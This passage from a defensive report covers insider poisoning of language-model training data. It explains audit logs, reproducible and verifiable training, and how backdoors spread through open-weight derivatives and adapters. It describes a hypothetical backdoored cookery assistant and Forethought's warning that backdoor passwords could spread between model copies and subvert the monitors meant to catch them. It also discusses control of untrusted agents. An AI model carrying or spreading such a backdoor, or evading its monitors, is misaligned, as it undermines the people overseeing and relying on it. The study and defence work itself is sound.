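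The fourth risk to the data comes from synthetic examples. The team member who generates them could use a private copy of the larger model, altered to favour one brand of olive oil, and label the results as the approved model's work. Banerjee and Aarne consider it critical to record which model generated each example, because subliminal learning works best when teacher and student share a base model. A label typed by hand would be easy to falsify, so it is safer to generate the examples on a shared server that automatically records the hash of the model's weights.

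A colleague could then check a few labels by generating the same examples again. This works only if the same model and prompt always give the same output, which they normally don't, even when the model always picks the most likely next word. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that outputs vary because a server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch changes the order in which the processor adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, removed this effect and got identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of a model with 8 billion weights. The fix reduced the amount of text the server could process in a given time by about 61.5%, and another team later cut the loss to about 34%. Regenerating examples exposes a false label, but not a fault already in the approved model.

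### From training to the server

During training, the fourth team member could add undeclared examples, or train the model a little longer after the official run had ended. A log that nobody can silently edit makes it harder to hide such a change afterwards. In the design that *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes, the software adds an entry after each training step, or at chosen checkpoints, that lists the documents used, the latest test results and a fingerprint of the new weights. It then computes

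*hₜ* = SHA-256(*hₜ₋₁* ‖ *entryₜ*),

where *hₜ₋₁* is the previous hash and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. If somebody later alters entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A person who controlled the only copy of the log could recompute them all, so the team should regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside the project. A rewritten log would not match the hash that person already had.

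The chain protects entries once they exist, but it does not ensure that they are true. A malicious program could list approved recipes while training on others. Similarly, a signature on a checkpoint shows who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but an insider with a key can sign a compromised checkpoint. Requiring signatures from two people helps prevent this.

Banerjee and Aarne would ideally save the weights after every training step, along with the data and settings that produced them, but they acknowledge that this would take an enormous amount of storage. One copy of a model with 1.6 billion weights takes 6.4 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, so saving a copy at each of 81,000 steps would take more than 500 terabytes. Hashes for the same steps would take less than three megabytes. A team can therefore record a hash at every step and save a full checkpoint only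 occasionally.

The tester could leave out a bad result or report results from a different model. To prevent this, the test report should include all the model's answers and the hash of the tested weights, and a colleague should rerun a random selection of the tests. These checks confirm that the results are genuine, but they won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger is not in the tests.

The release engineer could still upload a different model altogether. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve each release, and the servers to check periodically that the weights in use match the approved hash. They would prefer to build this check into the hardware, because it can fail if the engineer also controls the program that computes the hash. Teams also often compress a model before putting it on a server, which legitimately changes its hash. Unless a colleague can repeat the compression and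 get the same file, the team can't use the hash to tell whether the engineer swapped the model. The team should protect the system prompt in the same way, because a malicious one could contain a backdoor's trigger.

### Why is it hard to repeat a training run?

These records are only as reliable as the software that writes them. A colleague can test them by retraining the model from the recorded data, settings and starting weights, then comparing hashes of the final weights. If the first run used examples missing from the records, the second should produce different weights.

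But two honest runs usually produce different weights too. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Imagine a computer that keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The processors that train AI models split each sum into thousands of parts, and different processors combine the parts in different orders. In an example from *Hawkeye* (2026), the same calculation gives 0 on one NVIDIA processor and 0.0020 on another. Such differences can build up over a run, and comparing hashes can't show whether the weights differ because of rounding or because of a poisoned example.

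Many developers already make their training runs exactly repeatable on the same machines. *DASH* (2026) describes this as increasingly standard in industry, although it can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a large model whose developers enforce it throughout training to avoid expensive software errors. A colleague who can use the same machines could then reproduce the weights, but an outside auditor with different processors would still get different ones.

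*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for an auditor to repeat a training run on a different type of processor and get identical weights. The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds each intermediate result, and records which way the rounding went whenever a number was close to the boundary. The auditor copies those choices. The method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA processor. If the auditor's final hash differs from the trainer's, the two can find the first step that differs by repeatedly halving the section of the run in dispute. For a run of 81,000 steps, 17 comparisons are enough, and a judge then needs to repeat only the step they find.

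In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the differences between processors' results altogether. Their software, developed at the company Gensyn, performs every sum in a fixed order and keeps the training data in the same order however many machines are used. They used it to train a model with 1.6 billion weights and published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can repeat part of the run on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches exactly.

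At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, repeating one full-sized step would take about 15 minutes on one of the processors used in training, and repeating the whole run would take nearly two and a half years. They therefore propose that many people each check a small part. Somebody should assign the parts, because if volunteers picked at random from the roughly 810 stretches between checkpoints, 810 checks would leave about 37% of the run unchecked.

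### Checking a run without repeating it all

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a cheaper check. They noticed that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. For a piece of text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they measured this as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on *d*,

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. *M* should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't train on *d* when the records claim. Choi and colleagues also used the hash of the dataset to set the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing any example would reshuffle everything, so a trainer could not easily invent a different dataset afterwards that fitted the same checkpoints.

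Choi and colleagues' method caught invented checkpoints and runs that had skipped some of the declared data. Undeclared additions were harder to catch, because the memory test can check only text that the auditor knows about. Repeating part of the run exposed additions that made up as little as 5% of the text between two checkpoints, but that was nearly 25 million of about 490 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments came to only 420,000 tokens, which would be less than 0.1% of the text between those checkpoints. Choi and colleagues state that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the data for that does not exist until the model generates it.

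A later paper, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), narrows the first gap with a method that records a fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats a random selection of updates to check that the declared data produced them. If *k* updates used undeclared data and each has a chance *q* of selection, the chance of selecting at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*. If 1% of updates are selected and 250 are bad, that chance is about 92%. If only 30 are bad, the auditor would have to select 10% of all updates to reach about 96%. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the method reliably detected added data that Choi and colleagues' memory test missed.

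The table compares the four methods. Costs are multiples of the normal training time unless it gives another measure.

| Method | Largest language model tested | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | 1.3% extra computing, plus any retraining | Can miss small additions |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million | 1.2–1.4 for the trainer, 1.3–1.7 for the auditor | Auditor must repeat the whole run |
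| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | About 5 | Covers only pre-training |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 1.19 | Trusts a program on the trainer's own machine |

Liu and Sharma's method assumes that a trainer who controls the computer cannot alter or imitate the program that checks the run. This is an important weakness where insiders are concerned, because although the program was made hard to reverse-engineer, a determined engineer has plenty of time to try. Repeating the run independently on somebody else's computer does not require this assumption.

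The weakness in Donaghy and colleagues' work is that post-training offers an insider the best opportunity. Post-training can also be repeated exactly, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that two teams have made reinforcement learning fully reproducible. Another approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows an outsider that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) outlines a proof that fine-tuning used only data the trainer had committed to in advance, and *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports such proofs for models with billions of weights, where fine-tuning changes only a small add-on. Proofs of full training have been far slower. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes for one training step of a small image model, compared with six seconds for their own method.

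A company that trusts no single auditor could pay several firms to do the same training run. *Verde* (2025) describes a system in which a referee settles any disagreement between them. This works only if at least one firm is honest and the firms don't collude or all rent the same compromised data centre.

### What does a matching result prove?

Suppose the dishonest collector's rhyming examples are approved and added to the official dataset. A colleague then repeats the training run and gets exactly the same weights, including the backdoor. The match proves that the recorded data and code produced the model, but not that either was free of tampering. Donaghy and colleagues similarly say that their method does not remove biases from a model, although it lets an auditor identify exactly what data to examine.

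That is still valuable, because it forces an insider to leave the poison in the recorded dataset, where a colleague might find it years later and see who added it. Defenders then have to find the poison by inspecting the data, and even a good filter misses some of it.

Small models give the defender an advantage because they take less time to retrain. Donaghy and colleagues trained theirs in 28 days on 48 processors, but at the speeds they measured, ordinary software would have taken less than a week. Fine-tuning the cookery assistant on 50,000 examples would probably take only hours. The company could therefore repeat every run before release, on a computer that the original trainer can't use.

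Cheap retraining also helps an investigation. If a customer discovers the lighthouse trigger, the company could retrain the model once per contributor, leaving out that person's examples each time, and see which version stops rhyming. If it has found no trigger but distrusts one person, it could drop everything they supplied and retrain from a checkpoint they never touched. Retraining a frontier model from scratch would cost far more and delay the company's next release, so its managers would have a strong reason to dismiss a suspicion.

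### Plans A, B and C

In the research note it published on 7 January 2026, Forethought sorted companies' possible defences into three plans.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the finished model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliably stop anyone swapping a widely used model's weights or prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |

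Forethought suspected that leading AI companies were at Plan C but offered no evidence, so this is an informed guess. If it is right, an insider would not need to poison any data, because they could train a disloyal copy of a model and replace the audited one with it. Better auditing would not help, because nobody would have audited the copy.

The note treats Plan B as a stopgap. It would stop a swap, but auditors would have to find a backdoor without knowing what went into the model. Forethought thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time data poisoning could cause a catastrophe, because AI will have made the engineering easier. But if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, Forethought thinks they will most likely have Plan B. Plan A ought to be easier for the cookery company because its entire fine-tuning dataset would fit on a memory stick, but the company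 doesn't have enough people to check one another.

One goal of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is to prevent the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. Blockchain News reports that the company plans to keep comprehensive records of all critical development work and have AI search them for insider threats. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's safety policy now requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders at every level, including the chief executive. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has a section on external review of the company's risk reports. NDTV reports that in February 2026 Anthropic expected backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be especially hard to catch.

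Complete records of development would be a large step towards Plan A, but publishing that goal does not put the control in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in one of its risk reports. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations in Anthropic's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and outside suppliers had vetted them, many with weak screening. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) attributes the gap to a switch meant for internal tests, which turned off both logging and blocking. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

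This incident concerned dangerous answers, but it is also relevant to data poisoning. A company needs to know who its contractors are because their feedback can influence post-training. The fault also shows why blocking and logging should not depend on the same switch. If the cookery company's approval system fails, a separate log should still record what entered the dataset.

No company appears to have published enough for an outsider to tell which plan it follows. Finding out would require an independent test, such as having a trusted employee try, with the board's permission, to replace a model with a harmlessly altered copy. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise such exercises, with intelligence agencies testing companies' security and private specialists trying to poison their models.

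### Who controls the person in charge?

All of these controls assume that somebody can say no. In a six-person company, the founder may manage everybody's accounts, and could then approve a change under someone else's name or grant themselves an exception. Executives of large companies rarely have that kind of access, but they can order someone to skip a check because a rival is about to release a model.

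The practical remedy is to make overrides impossible to hide. The founder could give up their signing key, let someone else manage the accounts that approve changes, and have the system send each day's log hash to an outside auditor or a board member. The founder could still order a release without a test, but a colleague would have to carry it out, and the record would show that the test was missing. This doesn't help if the colleague obeys and the auditor never checks. Technical controls alone cannot stop a chief executive who appoints the auditor, controls the board and can dismiss anyone who objects.

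Collusion defeats approval by a second person more directly. If each of the six independently has a one in ten thousand chance of being dishonest (the figure used earlier for illustration), the chance that at least one is dishonest is about one in 1,700, and the chance of at least two dishonest people is about one in seven million. But the true risk of collusion is likely to be much higher, because accomplices are rarely independent. One may recruit the other, or the same intelligence service may recruit both.

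Choosing the reviewer at random makes it harder for an insider to get poisoned data approved. Suppose the collector has one accomplice among the other five. A collector who can pick the reviewer can send every change to the accomplice. If the software picks at random, the accomplice has a one in five chance of reviewing any given change and a one in 125 chance of reviewing three in a row. Requiring two reviewers would defeat a single accomplice, provided the honest reviewer recognised the poison. Large companies have more potential reviewers, but often only a few people understand a particular dataset well enough to judge it.

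### When AI agents write and review the code

A second approval adds little protection if both approvals come from the same model. Suppose a company lets an AI agent edit the training code and has another copy of the same model review the changes. The two copies have separate accounts but identical weights, so if one has a backdoor, the other does too. Forethought warns that a password for a backdoor could spread between copies of a model until most of those in use had it, and that an attacker could take over the models meant to report the attack.

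Agents can produce more code than people can read, so replacing the agents with people would be difficult. If agents propose 600 changes a day and a person needs five minutes for each, reading one day's changes would take 50 hours. The six could instead require human approval only for changes to the training data, filters, scoring programs, approval system and release process. A model from an unrelated developer could review everything else. Other code can also affect training, so the six should draw this boundary carefully and automatically send any change that crosses it to a person.

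Agents also need tighter permissions than the people they work for. Banerjee and Aarne suggest limiting potentially compromised models to narrow tasks, running them in isolated environments and monitoring what they do. In a training pipeline, that would mean an agent could propose changes to the dataset but not approve changes, hold a signing key or edit the log. The log should name the person who gave the agent its instructions, so that nobody can blame the agent for a change they asked for. These measures help whether the agent is misaligned or a dishonest employee is directing it. They become harder to maintain as companies automate more of their research, because waiting for a person's approval delays work that agents could finish in minutes.

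### What do these controls cost?

Delay is the main reason companies might not adopt these controls. Banerjee and Aarne say that many of their recommendations would slow work down enough to put the industry off, and call for research into less disruptive versions. For the six-person team, 15 approvals a day at ten minutes each would take two and a half hours, or about 5% of the team's working time. That is manageable, but waiting for a colleague to become free may take longer than the review itself. If the delays become too annoying, people start to share passwords or approve changes without reading them, which defeats the control.

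Secrecy also has drawbacks. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the filtering work between teams so that no insider understands all of it. They admit that this could produce worse filters and concentrate power in the few people who still see the whole system. It could also hamper safety research, which often depends on giving many people access to the newest models and data. The cookery company has only one person working on filters, so it could not divide the work.

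Some of these controls are useful even if everybody is honest. A second reader catches innocent mistakes, which are much more common than sabotage, and a repeatable run makes faults easier to trace. It therefore makes sense to begin with hashes, automatic logs and a second person's approval for releases. Exact reproduction across different processors, at about five times the cost, is easier to justify for a small model that will grade or filter for a larger one than for a recipe assistant.

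Screening staff is a more doubtful investment. Suppose a company of 2,000 has one malicious employee, and its screening flags 90% of malicious people and 5% of honest ones. The screening would flag about 100 honest employees and probably the malicious one. Investigating them all would be slow and unpleasant, and there would still be a 10% chance that the screening had missed the malicious employee.

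A screening programme might wrongly flag some of the company's most useful critics. An employee who objects to a rushed release may look much like an insider driven by ideology or a grievance. If complaining about safety brings an investigation, people will complain less. That would be especially damaging where the threat is an executive, since junior staff may be the only ones who see the order to skip a check. An executive with something to hide could also use the programme to remove them.

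A company can avoid much of this by monitoring changes to data, code and weights instead of employees' opinions, so that the same rules can apply to an outspoken critic, a loyal admirer and the chief executive. Background checks still make sense for people who hold signing keys or manage the logs. But whoever decides which employees to investigate should not report to managers those employees have criticised, and staff need a way to raise concerns with someone outside their chain of command.

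## What changes when a model is developed in the open?

A company can decide who may edit its data and weights. An open project may accept work from people whose real names it doesn't know, and it loses control of each model as soon as it releases it. However, outsiders can check an open project's work, though how much depends on what it publishes.

### Open weights, open data and open code

A developer can publish a model's weights, its training data and its code, which includes the filters, the training program and the programs that score answers. People often call a model open if anyone can download the weights, even without the data or code. DeepSeek published R1's weights without its data, whereas the K2-Horizon team published all three.

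| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can do | What the outsider still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Test, scan and fine-tune the model | What the model learned from |
| Weights and data | Also search the data for poison | Whether the developer trained on this data and nothing else |
| Weights and code | Also review the filters and scoring programs | Whether the developer ran this code, and on what data |
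| Weights, data, code and training records | Also repeat some or all of the training | Whether the data contains poison that nobody has recognised |

Suppose the cookery company releases its assistant with the rhyming backdoor still in it. An outsider who has only the weights must guess that the trigger involves lighthouses. If the company also publishes the training data, the outsider might notice the 50 strange recipes, unless the dishonest employee deleted them from the public copy. To detect that deletion, the outsider also needs the code and the training records. If the training run is exactly repeatable, they could then retrain the assistant on the public data and find that the result doesn't match the released weights.

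### Why weights are harder to review than source code

If the assistant were an ordinary program, a reviewer could find the line of code that made it rhyme, and the version history would show who added that line and when.

A line of code means the same thing to everyone who knows the language, but a weight means nothing by itself, because what it does depends on the weights around it. Reading 8 billion weights at one per second would take about 250 years, and no single number would mean "lighthouse". A number's place in the file doesn't give it a fixed meaning either. If a layer has three internal units, its developer could list them in any of six orders, rearrange their connections to match, and get a different file for a model that gives exactly the same answers. Real layers have thousands of units, which can be ordered in far more ways.

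Reviewers also learn less from comparing two versions of a model than from comparing two versions of a program, because fine-tuning may slightly change billions of weights, while a programmer's edit might be only twenty lines that they can read.

Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, a company's account of a demonstration on a small model, argues that open weights do not amount to transparency. It's true that people can't find a backdoor by reading the weights. But outsiders need the weights to use any white-box method, including Microsoft's scanner, so publishing them allows defenders to run checks that they couldn't run on a closed model.

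### How a backdoor spreads through copies

People may compress an open-weight model to run on a laptop, fine-tune it for a new task, merge it with another model, or train a different model on its answers. Each resulting model gets its own name and download page, and may inherit a backdoor from the original.

Many people share only an adapter, a small file of changes that a user adds to a base model. In the most common type, called LoRA, the adapter consists of two thin tables of numbers, *B* and *A*, which change a table of the base model's weights from *W* to

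*W′* = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds nearly 17 million numbers. An adapter with 16 columns in *B* and 16 rows in *A* needs only 131,072, less than 1% as many. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows experimentally that an adapter can contain a backdoor and still do its normal job well. Adding a stranger's adapter may therefore remove all the benefit of having carefully checked the base model. According to the abstract of a conference talk listed by OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, developers download, merge and ship adapters as casually as they install ordinary software, and almost nobody reads the weights.

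How far a backdoor spreads depends on how many derivatives each model has (*m*) and the share that keep the backdoor (*s*). The expected number of compromised models is multiplied by *m* × *s* in each generation. If each model has five derivatives and half keep the backdoor, about 24 of the 155 derivatives produced over three generations would be compromised. If only a tenth kept it, the expected total would be less than one.

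Nobody seems to have measured *s* for real derivatives, and it must depend on the method. Compression is meant to preserve everything the model does, which would include a backdoor. Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor considerably, particularly if the new data covers the same kind of work. Merging the model equally with a clean sibling halves every change the attacker made, so some defenders use merging as a treatment. But the merged model's users may never learn that one of the source models was suspect.

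A poisoned dataset can affect models with no common ancestor, because unrelated teams may download it. Mixing it into a larger collection may not make it much safer. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data, so a dataset with enough of them to plant a simple backdoor could still do so inside a collection a hundred times its size. Minnich and colleagues warn that such poisoning can let an attacker run code on someone else's computer.

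Developers can't recall a dataset or model once people have copied it. A company that finds a backdoor in a model on its own servers can replace the model for every customer within hours. An open project can delete its download page and publish a warning, but copies remain on laptops, company servers and other people's pages, and nobody has a complete list of who has them. Compressed and fine-tuned versions have different hashes from the original, so searching for the original's hash won't find them. Some programs fetch the latest version of a model whenever they start, so they would receive a repair automatically, but also any new backdoor.

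### Does openness help the attacker or the defender?

Openness gives a malicious contributor several advantages. A volunteer project may know its contributors only by their usernames, so it can't check their backgrounds, and it can't fire them or withhold pay if they misbehave. Reviewers are also scarce. In the open projects that Linåker, Osborne and colleagues studied, a few specialists tended to do the training, and an attacker can wear down an overstretched maintainer, as happened with XZ Utils. Publishing the code also reveals how the filters work, which Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep confidential.

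But closed models have insiders too. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, notes that an attacker could alter a company's own model through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Only the company and the people it invited could then examine the weights, whereas anyone can examine an open-weight model, and the developer can't stop them from publishing what they find.

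How much open development helps depends on whether anyone looks for backdoors. If ten outside groups worked independently and each had a 10% chance of finding a backdoor, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 65%. In practice, the groups would share many tools and miss many of the same things, so the real chance would be lower. Most small models on download sites probably have no outside group checking them.

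Defenders therefore gain most from openness when a model is small and widely used, and its developer publishes the data and code along with the weights. People can then afford to repeat the training and have a reason to do it. Defenders gain least when an anonymous developer uploads a small model and publishes only the weights, which leaves the training data as secret as a closed model's.

### What does a signature prove?

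To sign a model, the developer computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that a download is the model the developer released. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool that signs models this way.

A provenance record describes how a file was made. For ordinary software, an automated build service can sign a statement, called an attestation, that it built a package from a particular version of the source code. A set of standards called SLSA ranks these records by how hard they are to forge. An equivalent record for a model would name the base model, the datasets and the training code.

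In 2026, attackers showed the limits of such records with Miasma, a worm, which is malicious software that spreads by itself. Miasma stole developers' credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and used them to insert itself into software those developers published. According to *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, the first wave came on 1 June. The attackers had hijacked the credentials for publishing some of Red Hat's packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript software. They poisoned more than 90 versions of 32 packages, all with SLSA signatures. They poisoned another 57 packages on 3 June.

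Tenable, another security company, traces the campaign to a single developer's stolen credential and reports that the packages had valid records at SLSA's highest build level, Level 3. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, dates the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance to an earlier wave in May. The June attack resembled the work of a group called TeamPCP, but Unit 42 cautions that the worm's source code is public, so any competent attacker could have copied it.

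The most direct confirmation comes from JFrog, a company that makes software-distribution tools, which did its own analysis of a later wave. *Miasma Worm Returns to npm* explains that somebody pushed an unauthorised change to the source code of AsyncAPI, an open-source project. The project's legitimate release process then published the malicious packages with valid provenance attestations.

The statements in those attestations could all be true, since the packages did come from AsyncAPI's source code through its normal release process. But an attestation doesn't cover whether the person who changed the source had permission, or what the change does. Requiring a second person to approve every change before release might have stopped this one, if the attacker had not been able to turn that requirement off. Investigators can still use the attestations afterwards to find the change that caused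 the trouble.

The Miasma worm attacked software, not model weights, but it is a warning for people who publish models. A stolen account lets an outsider do whatever its owner could, which may include uploading a new version of a model. On 5 June GitHub, the website where many projects keep their code, disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories within 105 seconds, including one for fine-tuning language models. NSFOCUS reports that the attackers used an account they had exploited on 19 May. Either nobody had replaced its access token in the 17 days since, or the worm had stolen the new one. Investigators could read the malicious packages and work out what they did. A backdoored model released in the same way would have an equally valid signature, but its weights would be much harder to interpret.

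### What should an adopter check?

Suppose the cookery company wants to base its next assistant on a small model from a public download site. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, since a model that fails one of them isn't worth testing further.

1. Find out who made the model. An organisation with a reputation to lose is a safer choice than an anonymous account, and its own page is a safer source than somebody else's copy. The company should verify the signature, if there is one, or compare the file's hash with one that the developer has published somewhere else. It should do the same for any adapter or compressed version.

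2. Find out which records exist. The most useful are the name of the base model, the list of datasets, and the original weights to compare against. Microsoft advises organisations to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before they use it and after each update, as Pogorelec reports. Legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas direct tampering tends to make large changes in a few places.

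3. Scan the files and then the model. Microsoft distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model's files from harmful behaviour that the model has learned. Security software can look for the code, and a file format that stores only numbers avoids most of that danger. For learned behaviour, the company can run a trigger scanner and test the model on the cookery questions it will actually have to answer. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) adds that advanced AI agents can identify suspicious edits to weights.

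4. Decide which permissions to withhold. Whatever the earlier checks show, the company should give the model only the access it needs, isolate any code it writes, restrict its connections to the internet and require a person to approve consequential actions.

The second and third checks depend on each other. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Pogorelec's readers that no scan can prove a model safe, and that reliably detecting edited weights requires the unmodified original. An adopter will struggle to make this comparison if the uploader names the wrong base model or doesn't name one. Comparison also can't rule out a backdoor that was already in the base model. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the editing technique its researchers demonstrated, so a company with little time should prioritize the first and fourth checks, which also protect against more ordinary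 threats.

### What do the EU and US rules ask for?

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals with poisoning most directly in its requirements for high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants but would not include a recipe assistant. Where appropriate, high-risk systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. This applies even if the system uses an open-source model, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source AI does not cover high-risk systems. Most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by more than a year.

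Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the training content and provide technical documentation to companies that build on the model and, on request, to regulators. The Act waives the documentation requirement for most free and open-source models, although the documentation would help adopters trace where a model came from. Developers of these models must still publish the summary, but it describes the main data sources and could not reveal 250 poisoned documents.

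Models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties, including adversarial testing, incident reporting and adequate cybersecurity, and the open-source waiver does not cover them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per weight for each token of training text. For the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, this gives

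6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³,

or about a fourteenth of the threshold. Most small models therefore escape the stricter duties. So does nearly everyone who fine-tunes them, since the Commission's guidelines normally treat a company as the developer of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original's training computation.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It is voluntary, and its security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it agree to specify which attackers, including insiders, they intend to withstand. The recommended measures include running background checks on people who could access unreleased weights and checking training data for signs of tampering.

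The code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, and it ends when a developer publishes the weights. This makes sense for theft, because nobody needs to steal a file they can download, but it protects poorly against tampering. People go on downloading an open-weight model long after its release, and someone who replaced the official file could compromise everyone who downloaded it afterward.

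US guidance is voluntary and depends less on a model's size. In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published recommendations for developing generative AI securely, which include checking datasets for poisoning and tampering before training, tracking where the data came from, and protecting weights from unauthorised changes. NIST's 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning adds advice for people who use other people's models and data, such as scanning model files, choosing safe file formats and checking hashes. Neither document exempts small or open models, and a two-person project could follow much of the advice.

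### Four proposals for the most advanced models

Banerjee and Aarne think that market incentives alone won't produce adequate defences, and they make four proposals to the US government. One is the programme of test attacks on AI companies. It is modelled on Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to expose serious weaknesses in military networks. The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for developers that have large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure.

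Specialists would try to poison test copies of a company's systems, because poisoning a real training run could waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne admit that using copies makes the exercise less realistic. They are also unsure how to test poisoning of pre-training data, since later training may remove the effect.

They also want NIST to write voluntary standards with three levels of protection. The lowest would defend against criminal gangs and insiders with about ten skilled people and up to $1 million. The next would defend against ordinary operations by foreign intelligence agencies, with about 100 people and up to $10 million, and the highest against a state's top-priority operations, with 1,000 people, several years and nearly $1 billion. These levels would specify how strong each defence should be, which NIST's existing advice doesn't do. But a budget is a poor measure of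 the threat from an insider, who needs very little money to misuse access that comes with the job.

Another proposal is for the Department of Homeland Security to run a centre through which companies and government agencies would warn one another about attacks. Companies may fear that sharing details of data poisoning would break competition law, so the department would have to protect them explicitly. The proposed members are five AI developers, four cloud companies and four security agencies, but not the websites that distribute open models, which are best placed to warn people who have downloaded a compromised one.

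The remaining proposal is that government research agencies hire three programme managers, one each for detecting compromised models, securing the infrastructure that AI companies use, and getting useful work from models that nobody fully trusts. Their work could help small projects as much as large companies, provided the agencies publish the resulting tools.

Banerjee and Aarne limit their proposals to frontier systems, meaning models that match the most capable ones available at the time. This makes some sense, because a handful of volunteers could not run an insider-threat programme. But the limit leaves out small models that help to train larger ones. It also leaves out models that were once at the frontier, though people may go on using downloaded copies of them for years. A lighter requirement for widely used small models could cover part of this gap. For example, naming the base model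 and publishing signed hashes would take a volunteer project a few minutes per release.
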